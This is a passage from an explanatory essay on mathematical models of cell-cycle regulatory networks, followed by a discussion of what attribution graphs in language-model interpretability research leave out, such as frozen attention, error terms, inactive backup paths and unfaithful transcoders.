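A phase plane shows the behaviour from many starting points at once. It is a graph with R on one axis and X on the other, so each point is a possible state of the network and a simulation traces a path across it. A nullcline is the curve along which one of the two quantities is momentarily constant. Setting each rate to zero, with S at 0.2, gives

- R's nullcline: X = (4·E(R) + 0.2)/R − 1
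- X's nullcline: X = (4/3)·R

| R | X on R's nullcline | X on X's nullcline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| 2.00 | 0.75 | 2.67 |

X's nullcline is a straight line. R's nullcline falls until R is 0.42, rises until R is 1.14, and then falls again. The two curves cross once, at R = 0.74 and X = 0.98, which is the network's only steady state.

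To find out whether the steady state is stable, a modeller calculates how a small rise in each quantity affects that quantity's own rate of change. Near the steady state, each extra unit of R raises R's rate of change by 0.74, because R promotes its own production, and each extra unit of X lowers X's rate of change by 0.075. A steady state in a two-variable network can be stable only if the sum of these effects is negative. Here the sum is about +0.67, so small disturbances grow.

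The nullclines also show where the network goes instead. X changes much more slowly than R, so R stays close to one of the falling parts of its nullcline while X drifts. When R is low, X falls to about 0.77, where the low part of the nullcline ends and R jumps to about 2. X then rises to about 1.23, where the high part ends and R drops back to about 0.17. The corners of this cycle are rounder in a full simulation. The network is a relaxation oscillator like the one described for frog eggs.

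If the cell removes X at a third of the original rate (0.025 instead of 0.075), R's nullcline stays the same, but X's becomes X = 4·R. The curves cross at R = 0.24 and X = 0.95, on a falling part of R's nullcline, where the steady state is stable. The network settles there, although its wiring diagram has not changed.

Most models have more than two variables, so their paths don't fit on a flat graph. In their 2022 review, Tyson and Novák use an approximation in which they choose two quantities, hold one constant, and calculate where the other settles when the rest of the network has settled too. In their model of the frog cell cycle, the resulting curves cross at an unstable point and the network oscillates. To represent a cell that has not finished copying its DNA, they reduce the amount of Cdc25, the enzyme that switches Cdc2 on, to 40%. One curve moves, a stable crossing appears, and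 the cell waits before mitosis. When Cdc25 returns to normal, the stable crossing disappears and the cycle resumes.

### Two pictures of the cell cycle

Tyson and colleagues apply the same methods to a general network for cell division in organisms whose cells have nuclei. Its wiring diagram has three modules, all acting on Cdc2 (which they call Cdk1) bound to cyclin B:

- **Start of DNA copying:** Cdc2 and an inhibitor called CKI inhibit each other, which forms a toggle switch.
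- **Entry into mitosis:** Cdc2 activates Cdc25 and inhibits Wee1, which are the two positive loops found in frog eggs.
- **Exit from mitosis:** Cdc2 activates a protein complex called APC, which activates Cdc20, which leads to the destruction of cyclin B. This is a negative loop.

A signal-response curve can show how the activity of Cdc2, on the vertical axis, depends on cell size, on the horizontal axis. Mathematicians call such a graph a bifurcation diagram. *The oscillation of mitotic kinase governs cell cycle latches in mammalian cells* explains how to calculate one. The modeller removes the rate equation for the quantity on the horizontal axis, fixes that quantity at one value, and solves the remaining equations for their steady states. Repeating this for many values produces the curve.

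| Cell size | What the network does |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | The newborn cell is in a stable state with very low Cdc2 activity. |
| between 0.73 and 1.25 | The low state vanishes at a saddle-node bifurcation. Activity rises to a moderate level and the cell copies its DNA. |
| 1.25 | The moderate state vanishes and a large oscillation replaces it. |
| 1.46 | Activity has soared and collapsed. The cell divides into two cells of size 0.73. |

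Division halves a cell's size, which returns each new cell to the range where the low state attracts it, so the cycle starts again. If growth is exponential, a cell spends about 78% of its cycle growing to size 1.25 and the rest in the oscillation that divides it.

A biologist can use the wiring diagram to work out which proteins to alter. Wee1 inhibits Cdc2, so a cell without Wee1 should enter mitosis early. Tyson and Novák (2015) report in *Lessons from modeling regulation of the eukaryotic cell cycle* that this is correct for fission yeast. Deleting the wee1 gene makes cells enter mitosis at a smaller size, and extra Wee1 makes them larger. The diagram also shows where signals from damaged DNA, uncopied DNA and misaligned chromosomes act. It doesn't give the cell size at which anything happens, or show that a growing cell will pass through two stable states before it oscillates.

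The signal-response curve contains that information, and it also shows why the cell doesn't return to an earlier state. Once that state has vanished, the cell could get back to it only by shrinking. But the curve shows only the protein on the vertical axis, so someone who wanted to stop a cell from dividing could not tell from it which protein to block. A different network might also have a similar curve.

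Neither picture replaces a simulation. In Tyson and Novák's 2022 model of fission yeast, a cell is born at size 0.5 and its stable state vanishes at 0.85, but it does not enter mitosis until its size is about 1. As in the frog extracts, the network moves slowly just past the bifurcation. At the model's growth rate of 0.5% a minute, the cell takes about half an hour to grow from 0.85 to 1. Tyson and Novák can treat size as a parameter because the proteins adjust much faster than the cell grows.

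A bifurcation diagram can also omit some of the equations' behaviour. Earlier researchers plotted a bifurcation diagram of a budding yeast cell cycle model against cell mass and found two steady states. Lovrics, Csikász-Nagy and colleagues (2006), in *Time scale and dimension analysis of a budding yeast cell cycle model*, applied other methods to the same model and found evidence that the cell passes through several steady states.

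To test a model of this kind, modellers change or delete a gene in the equations and check whether the simulated cell behaves like the real mutant. With suitable parameters, Virginia Tech's *Budding Yeast Model* accounts for 120 of 131 mutants. The other 11 indicate parts of the mechanism that need revision. *Modeling the START transition in the budding yeast cell cycle* covers more than 200 mutants and fits 95% of them. These figures mostly measure how well the modellers could fit known results. Predictions made before the experiment, such as the 1993 prediction of hysteresis in frog eggs, are stronger evidence.

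### Options when the parameters are unknown

Boolean (on-off) models don't need rates. Gómez-Schiavon and colleagues recommend them for networks with many components and few measurements. *Scalable Steady State Analysis of Boolean Biological Regulatory Networks* reports that Li and colleagues used one such model of budding yeast to identify seven steady states and the states a cell visits during a full cycle. The model gives the order of the states but not cell sizes such as 1.25 and 1.46.

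A Boolean model of the toggle switch can mislead. Suppose each gene is on at the next step if the other is off now, and off if the other is on. The model then has two lasting states, each with one gene on, even if the real loop has too little gain to act as a switch. It also produces a false oscillation in which two genes that both start off turn on together, then off together, indefinitely. In the rate equations, two proteins that start at equal levels move to the balanced steady state and stay there unless disturbed.

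*A Model of Yeast Cell-Cycle Regulation Based on a Standard Component Modeling Strategy* (Laomettachit, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combines features of Boolean models, rate equations and random simulation as a compromise for networks too large to model in full chemical detail.

Random sampling of parameter values, which Ma and colleagues used in their search for adaptation, still uses the rate equations but cannot prove that a behaviour is impossible. If none of 10,000 random parameter sets produces an oscillation, the true share of sets that do could still be as high as 0.03% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

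A newer approach divides the whole range of possible parameters into regions and works out the behaviour in each. *Combinatorial Representation of Parameter Space for Switching Networks* (2015) describes software called DSGRN that does this for gene networks and stores the results in a database. A biologist can then search for regions with bistability or oscillation.

DSGRN treats each gene as switching abruptly between a low and a high rate of production. When two genes repress each other, each protein has a threshold above which it represses the other gene. The protein's steady level can be below this threshold at both rates, above it at both rates, or below it at the low rate and above it at the high rate. These three possibilities for each gene divide the possible parameter values into 3 × 3 = 9 regions. The network is bistable only in the region where the third possibility holds for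 both genes. Finding the network's region requires knowing whether each protein's steady level is above or below its threshold at each rate, but not the exact values.

Real genes respond less abruptly. For the toggle equations used earlier, DSGRN puts the start of bistability at a = 1, where a is the maximum rate of production. Setting the loop gain at the balanced state to 1 gives the actual threshold for each Hill exponent:

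| Hill exponent n | The toggle is bistable if a is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | no value |
| 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

The method works well for this toggle at n = 4 but is wrong by a factor of two at n = 2. It can also miss a switch. At a = 0.95, for example, the toggle is bistable with n = 10 but not with n = 4 or n = 100.

Kepley, Mischaikow and Queirolo (2022), in *Global analysis of regulatory network dynamics*, tested how often such errors occur. They drew 10,000 random parameter sets for the toggle and varied the Hill exponent from 1 to 100. Over 90% of the sets in the bistable region became bistable at some exponent, compared with under 1% of the sets elsewhere. The exceptions were near the borders of the region. This result strongly supports using the regions to decide where to look, but is weaker support for predicting the behaviour of a particular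 cell. The test counted a set as bistable if it became so at any exponent up to 100, whereas Kepley and colleagues note that typical biochemical models use about 5 or less.

The number of regions grows very quickly. A six-gene network involved in cancer has 10,368,000,000 of them. DSGRN can work out the behaviour in each, but checking every region against rate equations is not feasible. Kepley and colleagues checked two neighbouring regions, and DSGRN's predictions held for 995 of 1,000 parameter sets.

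### Many parameter sets can fit the same data

Even with good data, a modeller may not be able to determine the parameters. In the one-arrow example from the start, multiplying every rate by ten changes only how fast R responds, so measurements of steady levels cannot determine the rates. This is why Gómez-Schiavon and colleagues find measured half-lives so helpful.

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, found the same problem in all 17 published models they examined. They measured how much the simulated time courses changed when they adjusted different combinations of parameters. Some combinations had a large effect and others had almost none, a pattern they call sloppiness. In all but one model, changing the behaviour by a given amount took a shift at least a thousand times as large along the least sensitive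 combination as along the most sensitive one.

Gutenkunst and colleagues argue that fitted models can be useful even when very different parameters match the data equally well, because their predictions can still be precise. Their main example is a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors, with 48 parameters fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The fit left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50. Yet the parameter sets that fitted the data gave closely matching predictions of what the cells would do in new conditions, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

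An alternative to fitting the parameters is to measure each one directly. One prediction depended on 24 of the parameters. To roughly match the fit's precision for that prediction, an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within about 25%. If 23 were measured that precisely but the other was known only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction could become useless. This happened for about 18 of the 24 parameters.

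Measuring most of the numbers missing from a wiring diagram may not be enough to predict the network's behaviour, while a few experiments on the whole network may constrain the combinations of numbers that matter. The predictions are trustworthy only if the modeller reports their range across all the parameter sets that fit the data, because a prediction from the single best set doesn't show the uncertainty. Even that range doesn't account for errors in the diagram.

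Parameters estimated by fitting are not always so uncertain. Tyson and Novák's 2015 review reports that biochemists later measured many of the rates in the 1993 frog-egg model and obtained values close to the estimates. The biochemists didn't know about the model, so they had no reason to favour its values.

### A good fit can come from the wrong mechanism

Another objection is that a simulation can reproduce a behaviour without explaining it. In 1991, Goldbeter, Tyson, and the team of Norel and Agur each published a model of the frog cell cycle. All three models were loosely based on the same informal diagrams and produced oscillations like those in frog eggs, but their mechanisms differed. In Tyson's model, cyclin binds to Cdc2 and the active pair promotes its own activation. Goldbeter's model has no such positive feedback loop. In Norel and Agur's model, cyclin acts as a catalyst and is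 not part of the active pair.

The oscillations could not show which mechanism was right, but the models behave differently when cyclin is held at a fixed level. In Norel and Agur's model, Cdc2 activity then grows without limit, which contradicts an experiment by Solomon and others. The hysteresis measurements described earlier decided between the other two. The best reply to the objection is therefore to look for conditions in which rival models make different predictions. A modeller can also simplify the model to see which parts the behaviour depends on. Novák and Tyson reduced their 1993 model to two equations that still reproduced many features of the control of mitosis.

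It is harder to answer the objection that a model built on a wrong diagram inherits its errors. In their 1993 model, Tyson and Novák assumed that the enzyme opposing Cdc2 has constant activity, so their diagram left out the feedback through Greatwall, which biologists discovered later. The model fitted the data anyway. They explain that they had given the opposing enzyme a moderate activity and used an unidentified intermediate enzyme to delay the destruction of cyclin. By adjusting the parameters, they had compensated for the missing loops. Gutenkunst and colleagues note more generally that one pathway in a model can stand in for two parallel pathways in the cell.

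Modellers can check how much their conclusions depend on particular arrows. *A perturbation approach for refining Boolean models of cell cycle regulation* changes one or two arrows at a time in models of yeast and mammalian cells and records how the final states change. If changing one doubtful arrow changes a conclusion, a biologist should test that arrow first.

Dividing the parameters into regions also makes it practical to reject a diagram. *Model rejection and parameter reduction via time series* (2017) compares measurements taken over time with the behaviour that DSGRN finds in each region. If no region is consistent with the measurements, no choice of parameters will make the model fit. This test is more demanding than finding one set of parameters that fits, but a wrong network can still pass it. The usual next step is to disable one interaction in the cell and check whether the behaviour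 changes as the model predicts.

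## What nonlinear computation does an attribution graph leave out?

Biologists have to measure or guess most of the numbers behind a wiring diagram. Researchers who study a language model know all of its weights and can run it on any text, but the full calculation is too large for anyone to follow. An attribution graph shows a readable part of that calculation for one prompt. To make the graph readable, researchers hold several nonlinear steps fixed.

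### How researchers make the graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score for each token that could come next. At each token's position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time, using units called neurons. A neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read.

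*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that the AI company Anthropic developed. The first step is to train a transcoder, a simpler component that imitates the MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at once. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at each token, and an error of about 11.5%.

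Small errors build up from layer to layer. When the team replaced every MLP layer with the transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, they therefore record the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's, and add it back as a constant error term. These error terms have outgoing edges in the graph but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show where they come from.

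Next, the team also freezes the model's attention patterns and normalisation divisors. An attention pattern is the set of weights that one head in an attention layer gives to each position. Normalisation rescales the residual stream before each layer by dividing it by a measure of its size. Both the patterns and the divisors depend on the prompt, but the team records them from the original model's run and treats them as constants.

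Ameisen and colleagues call the result a local replacement model. It reproduces the original model exactly on the prompt it was built for, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder is good. Even if the transcoder had no active features, the error terms would supply the whole MLP output and the models would still match. In one of the team's example graphs, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt tokens and the other 39% to error terms. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the prompt.

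Each edge in the graph then has a simple formula:

edge from s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight adds up every route from the output of feature s to the input of feature t, either directly through the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. The full graph is too large to read, so the team removes the least influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

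### Why the edges add up

Once attention and normalisation are held constant, the only operations between one feature's output and another's input are addition and multiplication by constants. A feature's input is therefore exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

Suppose feature t receives input from feature P, with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6, and from feature Q, with an activity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8. An error term contributes −0.1, so the total input to t is 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.5.

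One nonlinear step remains, because a feature outputs its input only if that input exceeds a threshold, and outputs zero otherwise. If the threshold is 1, t has an activity of 1.5. Removing Q lowers this to 1.1, which matches Q's edge of 0.4. Removing P lowers the input to 0.3, which is below the threshold, so t switches off and loses 1.5 instead of the 1.2 on P's edge. The edges alone don't show how close t is to its threshold. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that such attributions assume the target feature is already active, so they don't establish that one feature makes another fire.

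### How this differs from linearising rate equations

The calculation for the ring of three repressors also replaced nonlinear equations with linear ones that hold only near one point. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function close to one point and diverges further away. This comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy. The linear equations for the ring kept every first-order effect, so they gave the correct response to any sufficiently small change in any protein. An attribution graph can be wrong even about tiny changes, because it holds attention and normalisation fixed.

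If a residual stream holds only two numbers, 3 and 4, a normalisation step that divides both by the length of the vector they form, 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8. If the second number rises to 5, the length rises to 5.83 and the first result falls to 0.51. Freezing the divisor at 5 would keep the first result at 0.6. Doubling both numbers leaves the real results unchanged but doubles the results computed with the frozen divisor.

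The two-site phosphorylation cycle is a closer comparison. The simplified cycle had two stable states when there was enough protein. If a modeller fixes the free fractions of the two enzymes at their values in one of those states, the rate equations become linear. They still give the correct amounts of all three forms of the protein in that state, but the other stable state disappears because fixing the fractions removes the competition for the enzymes that the switch depended on. Attention also involves competition, because a head's weights across positions must add up to 1.

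### A feature with no edge

Suppose an attention head reads two earlier tokens with values +1 and −1. It computes a score for each token, here 2 and 0. It then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights are e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and 1/(e² + 1) = 0.12, so the output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

On another prompt, everything is the same except that a feature F is active and lowers the first score by 4. The scores are now −2 and 0, the two weights swap, and the output is −0.76.

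| | Edge from first token | Edge from second token | Edge from F | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F inactive | +0.88 | −0.12 | none | 0.76 |
| F active | +0.12 | −0.88 | none | −0.76 |

In both rows, the edges add up to the correct output. F is the only cause of the difference, but it has no edge because it acts entirely through the attention pattern. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that the direct effects in such a graph are exact but do not account for features' impact on attention patterns.

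An ordinary first-order approximation would at least detect F and get the direction of its effect right, but it would underestimate the size. Around scores of 2 and 0, the output changes by 0.21 for each unit of change in the first score, so lowering that score by 4 should lower the output by 0.84. The output actually falls by 1.52.

The same gap appears in graphs of real models. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show how the model picked out that word from the rest of the text. In another test, the model has to say whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph shows that it answers "B" because of features on the token "B". A model that always chose the second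 option could produce a similar graph.

Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". Error terms can have the same effect. In one example, they scrambled the letters of a request for malware, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so they could not trace where the refusal came from.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study a wide range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The cases they published are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate measures how often the researchers found a graph useful, not how often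 it was correct.

Attribution graphs still commonly freeze attention. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats attention, normalisation and MLP nonlinearities as constants in its graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same with attention in an image-generation model, and acknowledges that its graph explains where information flows but not why the model attends there.

### Tracing why a head attends

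The obvious remedy is to explain the scores too, as *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) does. A score depends on two positions, the one that receives information (the query side) and the one that supplies it (the key side). The model multiplies a list of numbers from one side by a list from the other. If each list is a sum of features, the score is a sum of products, each involving one feature from each side. In the two-token example, F would now appear as a contribution of −4 to the first token's score.

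For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only where a chosen set of heads used them to compute attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on the text of each option, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. They could not fully determine how the model computed the "correct answer" features, because error terms hid some of the inputs.

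In their clearest example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, strong edges lead from features on the word "banana". As with F, the decisive influence was on attention. The heads that carried the edges explained the different answers, and the differences between the "banana" features did not. One set of heads attends when the colour fits the fruit, and another set attends when it does not. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

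The method still explains scores, not the final weights. A feature that raised both scores by 4 in the two-token example would appear as two large contributions, but the output would stay at 0.76 because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge having no automatic way to find the important competition between positions.

The team also had to give up some of the linearity that made the original graphs simple. If two features are five layers apart in a model with ten heads per layer, information can pass through any one of the ten heads or skip them all at each layer, which gives 11⁵ = 161,051 routes before counting positions. To avoid tracing all these routes, the team placed features at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. These features describe the residual stream and do not replace the MLP layers, so edges through MLP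 layers are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with the competition between tokens for attention. Its method, ACC++, needs neither a transcoder nor frozen attention. It takes one case of a head attending to a token and splits the attention score into contributions from earlier parts of the model. It removes these one at a time, starting with the most influential, and recalculates the softmax after each removal until the weight on that token falls below a chosen threshold. It reports the removed contributions as causes, then repeats the process for the earlier heads among them. A feature that raised every score equally would have no effect on the weight, so the method would not report it as a cause.

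An earlier version of the method used a linear approximation of softmax. On a task in which Gemma-2 2B has to work out which of two people receives something, that version produced graphs with an average of 7,086 edges, compared with 215 for ACC++. This suggests that many of the earlier edges were artefacts, but Franco and colleagues also changed how they split the scores, so the linear approximation may not have caused all of them.

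The smaller graphs are not always easy to read. Another language model wrote a short description of each edge's signal, and a judge model tested whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. Descriptions passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. ACC++ also treats each MLP layer as one unit, so it doesn't show the computation inside.

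Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most attention connections have no effect. In its case study, five heads accounted for 80% of an edge, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. The explanation is simpler but applies to the retrained model.

### Paths that were inactive

An attribution graph normally shows only features that are active on the prompt. To see what this can hide, take

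y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(1 − a)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At a = 1 the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so y = 1. The graph has a single edge, from a to y, with a value of 1, and a reader would expect y to disappear if a did. At a = 0, however, the first term is 0 and the second is 1, so y is still 1.

| a | Active terms | Edge from a to y | y | y after removing a |
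|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | first | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1 | first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | both | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 | 1 |

At a = 0.5 both terms are active and a's two effects cancel, so the graph correctly shows that removing a makes no difference. The function is the same in every row, but the graph is misleading whenever the backup path is inactive. Recalculating with the local replacement model could reveal the backup, because that model keeps its thresholds and lets inactive features switch on.

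Real models appear to contain backups of this kind. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but they needed fewer than half as many to get the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts doing so. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for finding such backups by removing a chosen set of components and identifying others that become causally important only after the removal.

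Inactive features can matter even when nobody removes anything. Lindsey and colleagues found that when someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features do not appear in the graph, although the model answers partly because they are off. Similarly, a drawing of the toggle switch that left out whichever protein was scarce would show no loop.

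The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an unfamiliar name, "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active on either prompt. This works only if someone can guess a useful prompt for comparison. On any prompt, tens of millions of the model's features are inactive, too many to include in a graph.

### The right output from the wrong mechanism

In the cases so far, the graph lacks some of the computation because its makers froze it or left it out. A transcoder can also compute the right answer in a different way from the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. The network handles each number separately, using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

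A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly this rule. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this list and produces all three outputs together. Training favours this feature because it replaces three active features with one. But the original network processes this list the same way as any other.

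In a simplified version, the extra feature's activity is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and the feature writes that value to all three outputs.

| First three inputs | Network's outputs | Outputs of the extra feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

The imitation is perfect on the repeated list, so the graph would have no error term to indicate a mismatch. Yet it would show the second and third inputs contributing to the first output, even though those inputs do not affect that output in the network.

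The mismatch is visible in the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. When Olah added a penalty for getting the Jacobian wrong, the transcoder no longer learned the extra feature, though some of its other features became slightly distorted. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and also argues that an exact match may be the wrong goal in real models, where many features share the same neurons.

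*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives evidence of the same problem in real language models, based on 13 publicly available transcoders. Some features closely matched a single neuron in the original model, and these made up about half of the active features in late layers. Only these features agreed well with the Jacobian of the MLP layers. The others also varied more between transcoders trained from different random starts.

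Many of the features that don't match a neuron still represent recognisable concepts that no single neuron does. But a graph that passes through them may show the wrong effect for a small change, even if the transcoder reproduces the model's activity accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built graphs directly from the most active neurons. In these graphs, they found features relevant to a model's expressions of distress, though error terms accounted for more of the output than in graphs built with some of the transcoders.

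### What interventions can test

The best defence of attribution graphs is that researchers can test them on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing the model's features. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features led to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on features for naming a capital. When the team replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the "Texas" step existed only in the graph.

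Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs for 20 prompts by removing the features in each graph one at a time and measuring the effect on later features in the original model. The sizes of the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences calculated from the graph, so the graph was a fairly good guide to how strongly features affected one another.

A stricter test compared how the local replacement model and the original model responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the directions of the two responses had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the responses diverged more in size than in direction. The team suspects that frozen normalisation is part of the cause. This fits the example in which doubling the residual stream doubled the frozen results but left the real ones unchanged.

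These tests are weaker in some ways than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the direct effect of one feature on another is "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the edge and the experiment both measure how the first feature's output affects the second feature's input along the same fixed routes. The real test is whether the effect carries on to a third feature and to the output, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in what the model writes. The researchers also usually changed whole groups of features at once, often by more than was needed to switch them off, and picked the layer where the change had the largest effect.

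Interventions are much better at exposing a false edge than a missing one. In the ReLU example, removing a leaves y at 1, so a single test shows that the graph is misleading. In the attention example, a reader of the graph would have no reason to test F. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed in their experiments as well as in their graphs. With attention fixed, removing F would change nothing, so the test would appear to confirm that F is irrelevant. If the model could recompute its attention, removing F would change the output from −0.76 to 0.76.

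### Graphs that can compute the output

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that even an accurate attribution graph is an incomplete explanation. The graph records how strongly one node influenced another on one input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can use it to compute the output without the original model. They contrast it with a computational graph, which contains the functions.

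For the attention head with two tokens, the attribution graph on the first prompt contains the numbers 0.88 and −0.12. A computational graph would contain the rule

output = (e^s₁ − e^s₂) / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores, along with the rule that F lowers s₁ by 4. From these rules a reader can work out the output for both prompts, or for any other scores. The difference is like that between a list of reaction speeds measured in one cell and the rate laws that produced them.

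Bushnaq and colleagues try to get closer to the model's own functions by dividing up its weights instead of imitating its layers. They split each weight matrix into many simple parts that add up to the original, and leave the nonlinear steps unchanged. They train the parts so that only a few matter for any given input, and so that removing any combination of the others barely changes the output. This requirement is meant to rule out parts that memorise one input, like the extra feature in Olah's example.

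The method does not yet fully ensure that supposedly unimportant parts can be removed without changing the model's predictions. The team searched for the most damaging way to remove these parts and measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, which is a drastic change.

They also acknowledge that the graphs they draw from these parts are still attribution graphs. They calculate the edges from slopes, including slopes through the softmax, which can badly understate an influence. Suppose a feature contributes 8 to the first score in the two-token example, bringing the scores to 6 and 0. The output is 0.995, and the first weight is so close to 1 that small changes in the score hardly affect the output. Multiplying the slope by the feature's contribution therefore attributes only 0.04 of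 the output to the feature. But removing the feature changes the scores to −2 and 0 and lowers the output to −0.76.

A computational graph would have to describe how the parts interact at each nonlinear step. A first look at MLP neurons in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters suggests that these interactions may be simpler than in the worst case, but the evidence is far from definitive.

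## What repeated computation does an attribution graph leave out?

A standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, computes each token in a single pass from its first layer to its last. Information also moves from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back to an earlier layer or an earlier token. An attribution graph of one pass therefore cannot contain a feedback loop, which is its main difference from the wiring diagrams of cells. The pass ends after a fixed number of layers, so its activity has no time to settle or oscillate.

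Feedback occurs when the model runs more than once. Each token the model chooses becomes part of the input to the next pass. Some models also apply the same layers repeatedly before choosing each token.

### One step and many steps

A simple equation shows how little a picture of one step can tell us about many:

x_next = r·x·(1 − x)

The diagram of one step has a single arrow, from x to x_next, whatever the value of r.

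| Step | r = 2.8 | r = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| long run | settles at 0.64 | alternates between 0.51 and 0.80 |

Both versions have a steady value at 1 − 1/r. Near it, each step multiplies a small deviation by 2 − r. This factor is −0.8 for r = 2.8, so deviations shrink, and −1.2 for r = 3.2, so they grow until x alternates between two values. The bifurcation is at r = 3.

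An attribution graph would also record numbers, but they wouldn't help much here. At x = 0.5, a small change in x has almost no effect on x_next for either value of r, and an output of 0.70 or 0.80 doesn't reveal whether later values will settle. Someone who knew the equation itself could work out the rest by repeating it. (The equation is only an illustration and not a model of a transformer, which works with thousands of numbers at once and usually chooses its tokens partly at random.)

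### Steps that disappear within one pass

The layers in a single pass run in sequence, and an attribution graph can omit some of those steps too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this with a tiny network with hand-set weights. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 (true) or −1 (false). It computes whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true.

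The first layer computes four intermediate values:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

So e is 1 if a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. f, g and h work the same way. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both conditions hold.

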